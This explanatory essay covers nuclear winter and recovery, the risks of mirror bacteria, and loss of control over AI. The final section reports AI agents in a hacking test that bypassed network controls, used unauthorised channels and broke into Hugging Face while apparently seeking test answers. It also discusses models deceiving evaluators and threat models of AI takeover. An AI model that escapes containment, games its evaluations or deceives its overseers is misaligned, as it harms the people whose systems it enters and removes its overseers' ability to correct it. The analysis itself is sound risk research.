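The death tolls from the smaller wars depend heavily on how people share food. If the whole world shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the grain that livestock now eat, there would be enough for everyone even after the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. The largest war would leave too little food even with these measures. Xia and colleagues left out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, all of which could save lives. They also left out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase the death toll.

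### How much soot would rise

All these estimates start from an assumed quantity of soot in the stratosphere. Recent wildfires confirm that soot can rise that far, but the fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 put at most about 20,000 tonnes there, while the smallest war in the table is assumed to put 250 times as much.

In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated how fire would spread through a city after a nuclear explosion and how high the smoke would rise. Much less soot reached the stratosphere, so the effect on the climate was milder. Critics objected that the simulated target contained too little to burn. The team later ran a simulation with far more fuel. This did produce a firestorm, but still only a small share of the soot reached the stratosphere.

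The same bomb could have very different effects on different cities, or on the same city in different weather. In 1945, Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. The National Academies also describe simulations by Wagman and colleagues (2020), in which fires whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres barely affected the climate, while more intense fires had larger effects. The smoke also rose much less in dry air.

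Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. This split goes back to the 1980s, when the weapons scientist Edward Teller argued that the effect on the climate was too uncertain to predict. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their scientists' judgement. There is less reason to build weapons for a first strike if even a successful one would starve the attacker's own people, which some scientists call "self-assured destruction". But many of the civilian scientists believe their work weakens the case for a first strike, so they have a stake in the answer too. The motives on either side are not evidence of how well a modern city would burn, which affects how much cooling to expect.

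The National Academies' committee reviewed the research but ran no models, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about what would burn and how people would behave. It concluded that nobody can yet give precise figures for the harm a particular war would do. It called for research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. According to Ross, a United Nations panel should publish a study in 2027.

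The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, the largest with 2,000 warheads, assuming that countries would fire about half their weapons. The largest war Xia and colleagues modelled uses 4,400 warheads, all on cities, so their figure of five billion deaths is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But half the soot could cause well over half the cooling, because smoke may block little extra sunlight once it is thick enough.

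Newer work often relies on the same disputed quantities. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, using existing simulations of wars that produce 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot.

### Whether the survivors could persist

Even the largest war in the table would leave about 1.4 billion people with enough food to stay alive. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself for many generations, which range from 150 to 40,000. The number of survivors would be more than 30,000 times the highest estimate. Groups of perhaps only 70 people may have founded the original populations of the Americas and Polynesia.

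The total number of survivors matters less than how many live close enough to have children together. A few thousand people in scattered bunkers might contribute little to later generations. A group on a remote island could last for centuries and then die out from disease, a natural disaster or fighting. But most people live on continents or large islands, where survivors could spread out and multiply.

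In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez considered a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity and left about 800,000 people. She thought extinction was still fairly unlikely to follow directly, partly because the survivors could live on stored food while they learned to produce their own. This argument fits a sudden pandemic better than a nuclear winter, in which billions of people would eat the stored food before they starved. But her conclusion probably still holds for nuclear war, because even the worst case in the table leaves more than a thousand times as many survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but warns that it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

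Some countries might avoid collapse. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape attack and could keep most of their technology and institutions through a nuclear winter. This is one reason he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Xia and colleagues also found that Australia would have more food than almost any other country. But that result depends on how well Australian wheat would grow in the cold, and they expected refugees to arrive from hungrier countries.

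### Whether they could rebuild

If Ord is right about Australia and New Zealand, industry would never disappear completely. About 30 million people would still have to maintain it without imported medicines, electronics and machine parts. They might lose the most complex industries and keep simpler ones, such as making steel and generating electricity. Recovery would then mean expanding an existing industrial society, which is much easier than starting again.

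If industry disappeared everywhere, the survivors would first need reliable farming. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), both find it encouraging that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age. This suggests that the invention of farming does not depend on a rare accident, at least in a favourable climate. Unlike the first farmers, the survivors would also inherit crops improved over thousands of years and books about farming.

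The climate may not stay favourable, however. Humans with mental abilities much like ours have lived through about three warm periods between ice ages, but took up farming only in the present one. Farming may have needed a stable climate to begin, and greenhouse gases have already changed the climate. Industrial farming has also damaged soils and used up much of the most accessible phosphorus, an essential fertiliser. Even so, Baum and colleagues think farming is far more likely to survive or return than to disappear for good.

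They are much less confident about industry. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced farming and large trading networks, but none industrialised. Only Britain did so independently, and its methods spread so fast that no other country had time to make the change by itself. Historians attribute Britain's success to its expensive labour and cheap coal, to its scientific culture, or to both. If industry needs a rare combination of conditions, survivors might take a very long time to industrialise again.

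Unlike eighteenth-century inventors, survivors would already know that machines work, and they would find plenty to copy. But they would have little coal and oil near the surface, because earlier generations have burned most of it. MacAskill gives this as one reason to leave the remaining accessible coal in the ground. Water and wind could supply power instead, and charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil.

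Metal would be less of a problem because, although miners have taken the richest ores, much of the metal is now in cities and landfills, often in purer form. Some of it would be hard to recycle with simple tools, though a blacksmith can reshape scrap steel without melting it. A nuclear war would also destroy or contaminate many of the cities where survivors would look for metal.

Skills may be harder to replace than materials. A manual can explain how a lathe works, but people learn to use one well by practising with someone who already can. If nobody ran a factory for fifty years, almost everyone who had ever done so would be dead. Baum and colleagues therefore think industry, if it returns, is most likely to return early.

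The survivors would also face new dangers. If countries fired only half of their weapons, whoever controlled the rest could fight another war. Hunger might bring armed groups to power, since grain is easy to store, tax and seize. Some survivors might blame industry for the war and refuse to rebuild it.

Baum and colleagues drew their curves by hand to emphasise that their judgement is tentative. If industry were lost, they think it would be about as likely to stay lost as to recover. They also expect each new civilisation to be smaller than the last, mainly because it would have less fossil fuel, though they are not confident of this. Their even odds seem too pessimistic for a nuclear war that spares much of the southern hemisphere, but reasonable for a disaster that destroys industry everywhere.

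### What past collapses can show

Historians can study many collapses, but none of them was global. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp surveys thousands of years of collapses and argues that the fall of an empire often left ordinary people better off, because they escaped its taxes and could support themselves from the land. People even grew taller after the fall of Rome. But he expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because most people now depend on a global economy and cannot grow their own food, and because governments have nuclear weapons.

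Rome also shows how slow recovery can be. The city shrank from about a million people to perhaps 30,000, and did not reach a million again until the 1930s. But the eastern half of the empire survived for centuries, and people in the west kept farming. Other societies preserved knowledge that western Europeans had lost and later passed it back to them.

MacAskill uses Hiroshima as an example of fast recovery, since the city had regained its earlier population by the late 1950s. But the rest of Japan helped rebuild Hiroshima, and Japan could trade with other countries. After a global war, most ruined cities would have no such help.

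The death toll in the Americas is a closer comparison. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population after colonists arrived. Indigenous peoples survived and went on farming, even though they also faced conquest. We can learn little from their history about how quickly they would have rebuilt their states on their own, because the conquerors prevented them from doing so.

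Past collapses are good evidence that people can survive enormous losses and continue to farm, but weak evidence about whether industry could recover, because no industrial society has ever lost its industry and rebuilt it without outside help. The absence of a permanent, worldwide collapse from the historical record is also weak evidence that civilisation would recover, because of observer selection. After such a collapse, there would be no civilisation left to study the record.

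### Facing the same dangers again

Recovery would not make humanity safe. A society that rebuilt its industry would eventually be able to make nuclear weapons again, which would return it to the time of perils.

Suppose that each passage through this period has a 5% chance of ending in extinction, a 15% chance of ending in collapse and an 80% chance of ending in lasting safety. These figures are invented for illustration. Let r be the chance of recovering from a collapse, and P the chance of eventually reaching safety. Humanity can reach safety on the present passage, or it can collapse, recover and face the same odds again, so

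P = 0.80 + 0.15 × r × P, which gives P = 0.80 / (1 − 0.15r).

| Chance of recovery (r) | Eventual safety | Eventual extinction | Permanent collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 90% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 86% | 5% | 8% |
| 0% | 80% | 5% | 15% |

Even if civilisation always recovered from collapse, it would not be guaranteed safety, because each new passage carries another risk of extinction. The chance of recovery changes the total only modestly, because 85% of passages do not end in collapse. The figures are rounded.

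The chance of recovery, r, matters far more once a collapse has happened. If P is the chance of eventually reaching safety from an intact civilisation, the chance after a collapse is r × P, or about 83% if r is 0.9 and 43% if r is 0.5. A collapse reduces humanity's chance of reaching safety by a share 1 − r, while extinction reduces it to zero. With a 90% chance of recovery, a collapse is a tenth as bad as extinction by this measure, which ignores the suffering of the people who live through it.

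This model assumes that the odds are the same on every passage. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, by the pseudonymous forum writer Arepo, lets them change with each collapse. Arepo expects every civilisation to use up the resources that are easiest to reach. The first to rebuild might still find useful coal, but later ones probably would not, and accessible phosphorus might run out after two or three attempts. The number of times humanity could start again would then limit it more than the time it had left. A nuclear war would also do more lasting harm than a pandemic with the same death toll, because it would destroy materials that many later civilisations could have used.

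The odds could also improve. People who knew that an earlier civilisation had destroyed itself might handle dangerous technology more carefully. A long gap might help too, since forests would regrow and much of the extra carbon dioxide would leave the air over 10,000 years.

*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) proposes a simpler model that separates the present time of perils from all later ones. It leaves out the stage of bare survival after a collapse because Rodriguez found that humanity would almost certainly get through it. Later civilisations would have to survive crises like the Cuban missile crisis with almost no fossil fuels, but they would have at least one catastrophe to learn from.

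To add this distinction to the earlier calculation, suppose the present passage keeps its odds, but each later one has a 20% chance of extinction, a 40% chance of collapse and a 40% chance of safety. If the chance of recovery is still 90%, the chance that a civilisation that has just recovered eventually reaches safety is 0.40 / (1 − 0.40 × 0.9), or 62.5%. Humanity's chance today falls only from 92% to 88%, but its chance just after a collapse falls from 83% to 56%. A collapse is now more than a third as bad as extinction.

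Arepo's most detailed model follows the time of perils year by year, so it can also include smaller setbacks. In one example, the risk of a catastrophe that sets civilisation back to an earlier stage is 0.2% a year. An economic depression that delayed progress by ten years would add about 2 percentage points to the risk of such a catastrophe before humanity reached safety. If the catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term prospects by a fifth, the depression would reduce them by about 0.4%.

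## Mirror bacteria: a release that could not be recalled

After a nuclear war, the soot would eventually clear and survivors could start to rebuild, but a harmful organism reproducing in the wild would persist. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about an organism of this kind that nobody has made yet, a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which they published alongside a 299-page technical report, argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues would impose the same burden of proof.

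### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left glove and a right glove have the same parts, but a left glove will not fit a right hand however it is turned. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality, and living things mostly use only one form. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that natural amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are almost all left-handed, while sugars are right-handed. Molecules in a cell work by fitting together, so an enzyme that breaks down one form often cannot break down the other. People cannot digest left-handed glucose, for example, although The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they can taste it.

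In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. It would grow exactly as its ordinary counterpart does if it had suitable food. Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and some are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and the risks of a self-replicating mirror organism as "extraordinarily high".

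### Food, predators and immune systems

Many of the nutrients that other bacteria live on would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, as The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* points out. Many ordinary bacteria grow well in the laboratory on such nutrients alone, and their mirror versions should too, because the chemistry would be identical. Adamala and colleagues think that many natural environments, including animals' bodies, contain enough of these nutrients. The chemistry behind this part of the argument is well tested, but it doesn't establish how fast a mirror bacterium would grow in competition with other microbes.

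In nature, single-celled predators and viruses called phages kill bacteria in enormous numbers. A phage has to attach to a bacterium's surface and then use the cell's machinery to copy itself. Neither step should work on a mirror cell, so Adamala and colleagues are confident that natural phages could not infect one. They are less sure about predators that swallow bacteria whole. They claim that many of these predators would fail to digest a mirror bacterium, but no mirror bacteria exist to test this on, so the claim is an inference from how digestion works.

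The immune system is the most important barrier for people. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body detects them with receptors that recognise molecules typical of microbes, then kills them. According to *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, virtually all of those molecules are handed, and white blood cells also depend on handedness to find, swallow and digest bacteria. Some of the body's antibacterial proteins work regardless of handedness, but it is unclear what would prompt the body to produce them if the receptors did not respond.

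The slower, adaptive part of the immune system can learn to make antibodies against new targets, in principle including mirror molecules. But it normally must first cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces. In experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. The researchers fear that mirror bacteria could therefore multiply unchecked in the body and might be lethal.

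Those experiments tested isolated proteins, and a whole bacterium might behave differently. For example, a growing infection would injure the body's own cells, which might alert the immune system in another way. Much of the evidence on treatment also concerns single components. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*, a computer study of how antibiotics bind, supports the expectation that many existing drugs would work poorly, but it does not involve living bacteria or patients.

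Reversed handedness could also make a bacterium less dangerous. British science advisers have pointed out that it might interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Adamala and colleagues answer that a mirror bacterium might not need special means of attack, because if the immune system failed to stop it, multiplying in the victim's tissues could be enough to cause harm.

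The least certain part of the argument is that mirror bacteria would spread through the world's ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues compare them to an invasive species with few natural enemies, and say animals would carry them from place to place. They cannot rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Nobody could confirm this without making the organism, so scientists are in much the same position as the physicists before the Trinity test.

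The barriers all depend on how much handedness matters, so it would be a mistake to multiply the chances of getting past each one as if they were independent. If handedness matters as much as Adamala and colleagues think, a mirror bacterium would probably get past phages, predators and immune systems together, but several of these barriers might hold if it matters less.

### Why a small leak could be enough

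The amount of a chemical that spills limits the harm it can do, but a few escaped bacteria can multiply into trillions. The number that escape therefore matters much less than whether they divide faster than they die.

Suppose each cell divides at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, independently of the others. Let q be the chance that one cell's descendants all die out eventually. The next event is a death with probability d/(b + d). Otherwise the cell divides, and both new lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

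q = (d + bq²) / (b + d).

If deaths are at least as frequent as divisions, q = 1 and every leak dies out. If divisions are more frequent, q = d/b, and the chance that a leak of n cells dies out is (d/b)^n. The rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| Divisions for each death | One cell dies out | Ten cells die out | 100 cells die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Certain | Certain | Certain |
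| 1.01 | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 1.33 | 75% | 6% | About 1 in 3 trillion |

A small advantage therefore makes a large difference. Real rates would vary from place to place, and a mirror bacterium would need an advantage in only one environment, as long as it could keep spreading from there.

Reproduction also makes removal difficult. If a disinfectant killed 999,999 of every million cells, the survivors could restore the population in 20 doublings. To eradicate the bacteria, people would have to kill every one or make deaths outnumber divisions everywhere, including in soil and wild animals. As the bacteria spread, they would evolve, and some might become resistant to whatever people used against them.

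WHO expects a few existing antibiotics would still work, because they have no handedness or contain both forms. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, though they would struggle to make and distribute them quickly enough. WHO thinks protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. Releasing mirror phages could reduce the bacteria's maximum numbers but would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms", according to the technical report, as quoted by the journalist Hanks.

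Engineers could try to prevent an escape by making the bacteria dependent on a substance not found in nature. Adamala and colleagues argue that mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that another laboratory could produce a version without it. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where one of Adamala's co-authors works, also argues in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that no containment strategy would offset the risk.

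Once mirror bacteria had spread widely, it would be practically impossible to remove them from the environment. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on how many crops, animals and people they could kill. Survivors might protect themselves with drugs and sealed farms, and over many generations natural predators might evolve to eat mirror cells, but both might come too late to prevent mass starvation. It is still uncertain whether the irreversible harm would lead to ruin, but the argument that it would is better supported than the one against genetically modified crops, because Adamala and colleagues describe how the damage could happen.

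### The critics and the replies

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would spread. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said they would be at a competitive disadvantage and likened a ban at this stage to banning the transistor. If a shortage of usable food slowed their growth enough, they would die faster than they divided, and any leaked population would disappear.

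Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, but think that escaping predators might more than compensate. Nobody has measured how these effects would balance. Ellington's argument is most convincing for soil and water, where a mirror bacterium would have to compete with many other bacteria. It is less convincing for blood and internal organs, which contain few bacteria in a healthy animal. A mirror bacterium that spread between animals could still do enormous damage, even if it hardly grew elsewhere.

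Some of Adamala's co-authors also emphasise how little anyone knows. Michael Kay, a biochemist, said they did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. Most of the 38 were sceptical of the danger at first. They argue for a ban without a precise probability because they see so little benefit in making the organism. Mirror bacteria might one day produce mirror molecules for drugs, but chemists can make those molecules in other ways.

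Other scientists worry more about what a ban would do to useful research. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, told Nature that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. The research has already produced medicines, and The Straits Times reports that more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including one for dialysis patients.

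Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, so Ellington's comparison with the transistor is too sweeping. But they also want to prevent the production of certain components that would bring a complete mirror cell closer, and scientists disagree about how early restrictions should begin. Earlier restrictions would give more protection but would also stop more research that has nothing to do with making life. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for an urgent effort to bridge the opposing views. Ting Zhu's own laboratory in Hangzhou works on mirror-image biological systems, so early restrictions would affect his research. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued at a June 2026 panel for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy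 Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

### How much time is left

Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the ability to create mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. In February 2026, WHO still gave the same estimate of at least a decade. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50, depending on how many of the remaining steps prove hard. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

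These are judgements about engineering that nobody has done, so even the lower end is uncertain. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported an artificial cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times notes that it was neither mirror life nor fully alive, but sees it as a sign of the field's rapid progress. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that an AI model more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria.

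### Funding bans and calls for a moratorium

Several American research funders have said they will not support attempts to make mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists discussed the risks in 2025 at meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester and at the US National Academies. Such meetings can influence what scientists do but cannot prohibit research. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post about the debate, describes the Manchester and National Academies meetings as attempts to decide at what point research should be prohibited.

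The international bodies have also given advice but made no rules. WHO recommends its existing guidance on responsible research. The UN board proposes a global forum to agree on limits and strengthen monitoring. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has gone further by calling for a precautionary global moratorium, but it is an advisory committee and cannot impose one.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. It classes this work as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful. Scientists who start such work by accident must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

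The policy has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded work, and it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would require a new law. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, remains legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, August 2026) reported that the rules were due to take effect in mid-November. The experts it quotes feared that the policy would weaken epidemic preparation, but their criticism concerns research on ordinary pathogens.

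No binding worldwide ban on creating mirror life exists. In July 2026, RAND, an American research institute, proposed a strategy for preventing its creation anywhere. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the United States should begin by working with other scientific powers, especially China, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

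### Why restraint was possible

Scientists gave up very little by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. No company sold them, no patients depended on them, and researchers could pursue the medical uses of mirror molecules without the bacteria. Funders also had influence, since few laboratories could attempt the project without a large grant. The Biologist reports that the scientists behind the Science paper believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

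The warning is harder to dismiss because it also came from scientists who had reason to want the opposite conclusion. Kate Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself, but told The Express Tribune that she gave it up after understanding the risks (*'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*). Two of her co-authors, writing in Think Global Health, count two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group, though their prestige does not prove them right.

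Biologists had restricted their own research before. In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, and relaxed them as experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared. Berg and his colleagues wanted to continue their research and could learn from small, contained experiments. Adamala and colleagues reject that approach for mirror bacteria because, after a single escape, it might be too late to apply what was learned.

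Restraint will become harder if the cost falls and more groups acquire the skills. Suppose each capable group has a 1% chance of going ahead, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 95% with five groups, but only 13% with 200. RAND's strategists think some might proceed because they reject the warning, trust their own containment or hope to build a weapon. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that governments cannot wait for harm to appear before regulating, as they do with most technologies, because the first successful experiment could spread the knowledge needed to repeat it.

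## Loss of control over AI and the incidents of 2026

Companies already run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People stopped the intrusion and repaired most of the damage. Some researchers fear that a similar failure by a much more capable system would be impossible to repair, because the system would prevent anyone from correcting it.

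People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer stop or correct it. This need not be an irreversible catastrophe, since they might regain control later or live tolerably without it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count humanity as surviving even if AI systems hold political power, as long as people can still make meaningful choices about their own lives. They count humanity as lost if people die out, remain drastically reduced in number for thousands of years, or lose that freedom.

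### The one-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will get only one try at building a superhuman AI system safely. Their argument has five main premises:

1. If nobody stops them, developers will build an AI system that outperforms humanity at almost every mental task.
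2. Developers cannot choose the goals of such a system. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good scores.
3. Whatever its goals are, the system will have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. If it comes into conflict with humanity, it will win.
5. Developers can test a system safely only while it is too weak to win, and good behaviour at that stage is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

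If all five are true, the first system strong enough to win would have to be safe from the start, because nobody could correct a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left.

The second and third premises draw on two older ideas that the philosopher Kasirzadeh summarises in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). One is that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The other is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine that has to solve a famous mathematical problem takes over the earth's resources to build more computers. It is not hostile to people, but they need the same resources.

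AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a milder version, in which AI systems control the future and direct it in ways that conflict with human welfare, but do not necessarily kill everyone. In a November 2026 interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligent AI would go catastrophically wrong if people built it with current methods and understanding, which leaves open that better methods might work.

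The fifth premise, which limits humanity to a single try, depends on how many dangerous systems would pass the tests. Suppose that half the systems a company trains would seize control if they could, and that every safe system passes. If one dangerous system in ten also passes, a system that passes still has a 9% chance of being dangerous. If nine in ten dangerous systems pass, the chance is 47%, and the company has learned almost nothing. TVW mentions reports that models have tried to deceive evaluators in simulations, which makes a high pass rate more plausible. But the evaluators noticed, so those models were not yet good at deceiving them.

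The fourth premise has the least support. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from resources and coordination. A new system might start with few resources and little coordination, while people own the factories and power stations. But Cappelen and colleagues think the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. Companies and armies might put millions of AI systems of roughly human ability in charge of weapons and much of the economy. People would then have handed over the resources themselves.

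### Learning from smaller failures

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued instead for releasing weaker systems first, to avoid situations with "one shot to get it right". Weak systems do limited harm when they fail, so developers can find and correct the cause before building stronger ones. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what developers learn should still apply to the next.

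Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weak systems will fail in correctable ways. But they argue that however small the steps in which AI improves, one of them will make it able to defeat humanity for the first time, and nobody can check beforehand that the earlier corrections will still work after that step.

How abruptly the danger begins therefore matters a great deal. If the first system to attempt a takeover has a 5% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that people get an unmistakable warning and another try. But a system that could judge its own chances might behave well until they were high, and then there would be no failed attempts to warn people. The gradual approach is much safer if dangerous systems attempt a takeover before they are likely to succeed.

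Learning from failures is only part of what might save humanity. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories". Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research needed to make it so. If extremely powerful AI is developed anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

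Humanity survives if any one of these four safeguards works. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that those before it have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the chance of destruction is about 6%. For it to be below 1%, each safeguard would have to work more than 68% of the time.

That is more demanding than it may sound, because each figure has to hold in a world where the earlier safeguards have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues also define survival as lasting a few thousand years, which is a long time for a ban or a scientific barrier to hold. They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in at least one of the stories. The argument is a good reply to people who consider the risk negligible, but we cannot use it to determine whether the chance of destruction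 is 1% or 50%.

### A single blow or accumulated damage

Yudkowsky and Soares describe what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with an accumulative catastrophe, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions over a long period. These disruptions make society less resilient until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

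The smaller disruptions are familiar problems such as misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions, criminal misuse, and political and economic instability. Researchers usually treat these as ethical or social risks, separate from existential ones, which Kasirzadeh thinks is a mistake. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible harm.

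Suppose a healthy society has a 99.9% chance of absorbing each severe shock, such as a war or a financial crisis. Over ten shocks, its chance of collapse is about 1%. If AI-driven fraud, unemployment and distrust reduced the chance of absorbing each shock to 95%, the chance of collapse over ten shocks would rise to about 40%. Historians might blame the last shock for the collapse, even though the shocks were no larger or more frequent than before.

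The accumulative hypothesis is better at explaining how a society might collapse than why it would never recover. Bostrom's doubts about unrecoverable collapse apply here too. Accumulated damage is more likely to be permanent if people have also handed so much authority to AI systems that they can no longer take it back.

People might also notice the damage and act. *What failure looks like is not an existential risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the public will recognise a dangerous use of AI and ban it well before a catastrophe, with the example of talks between the United States and China about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. But that danger is unusually easy to recognise. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change suggests that slow harms with many causes are harder to ban.

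### The breaches of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and entered parts of OpenAI's own research network as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

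The agents do not seem to have been trying to cause damage. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, largely with the help of its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke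 some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. This was on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

The breach caused real harm, but most of it was easy to undo. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, classes the breach as direct harm to property and organisations. A company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers. Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, reported that Hugging Face had also checked the software it distributes and found it clean, so the intrusion did not spread to its users that way. As far as is known, the models never left OpenAI's control, so OpenAI could shut them down. A company cannot take back information that someone has copied, but losing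 some internal data does not threaten its survival, let alone humanity's.

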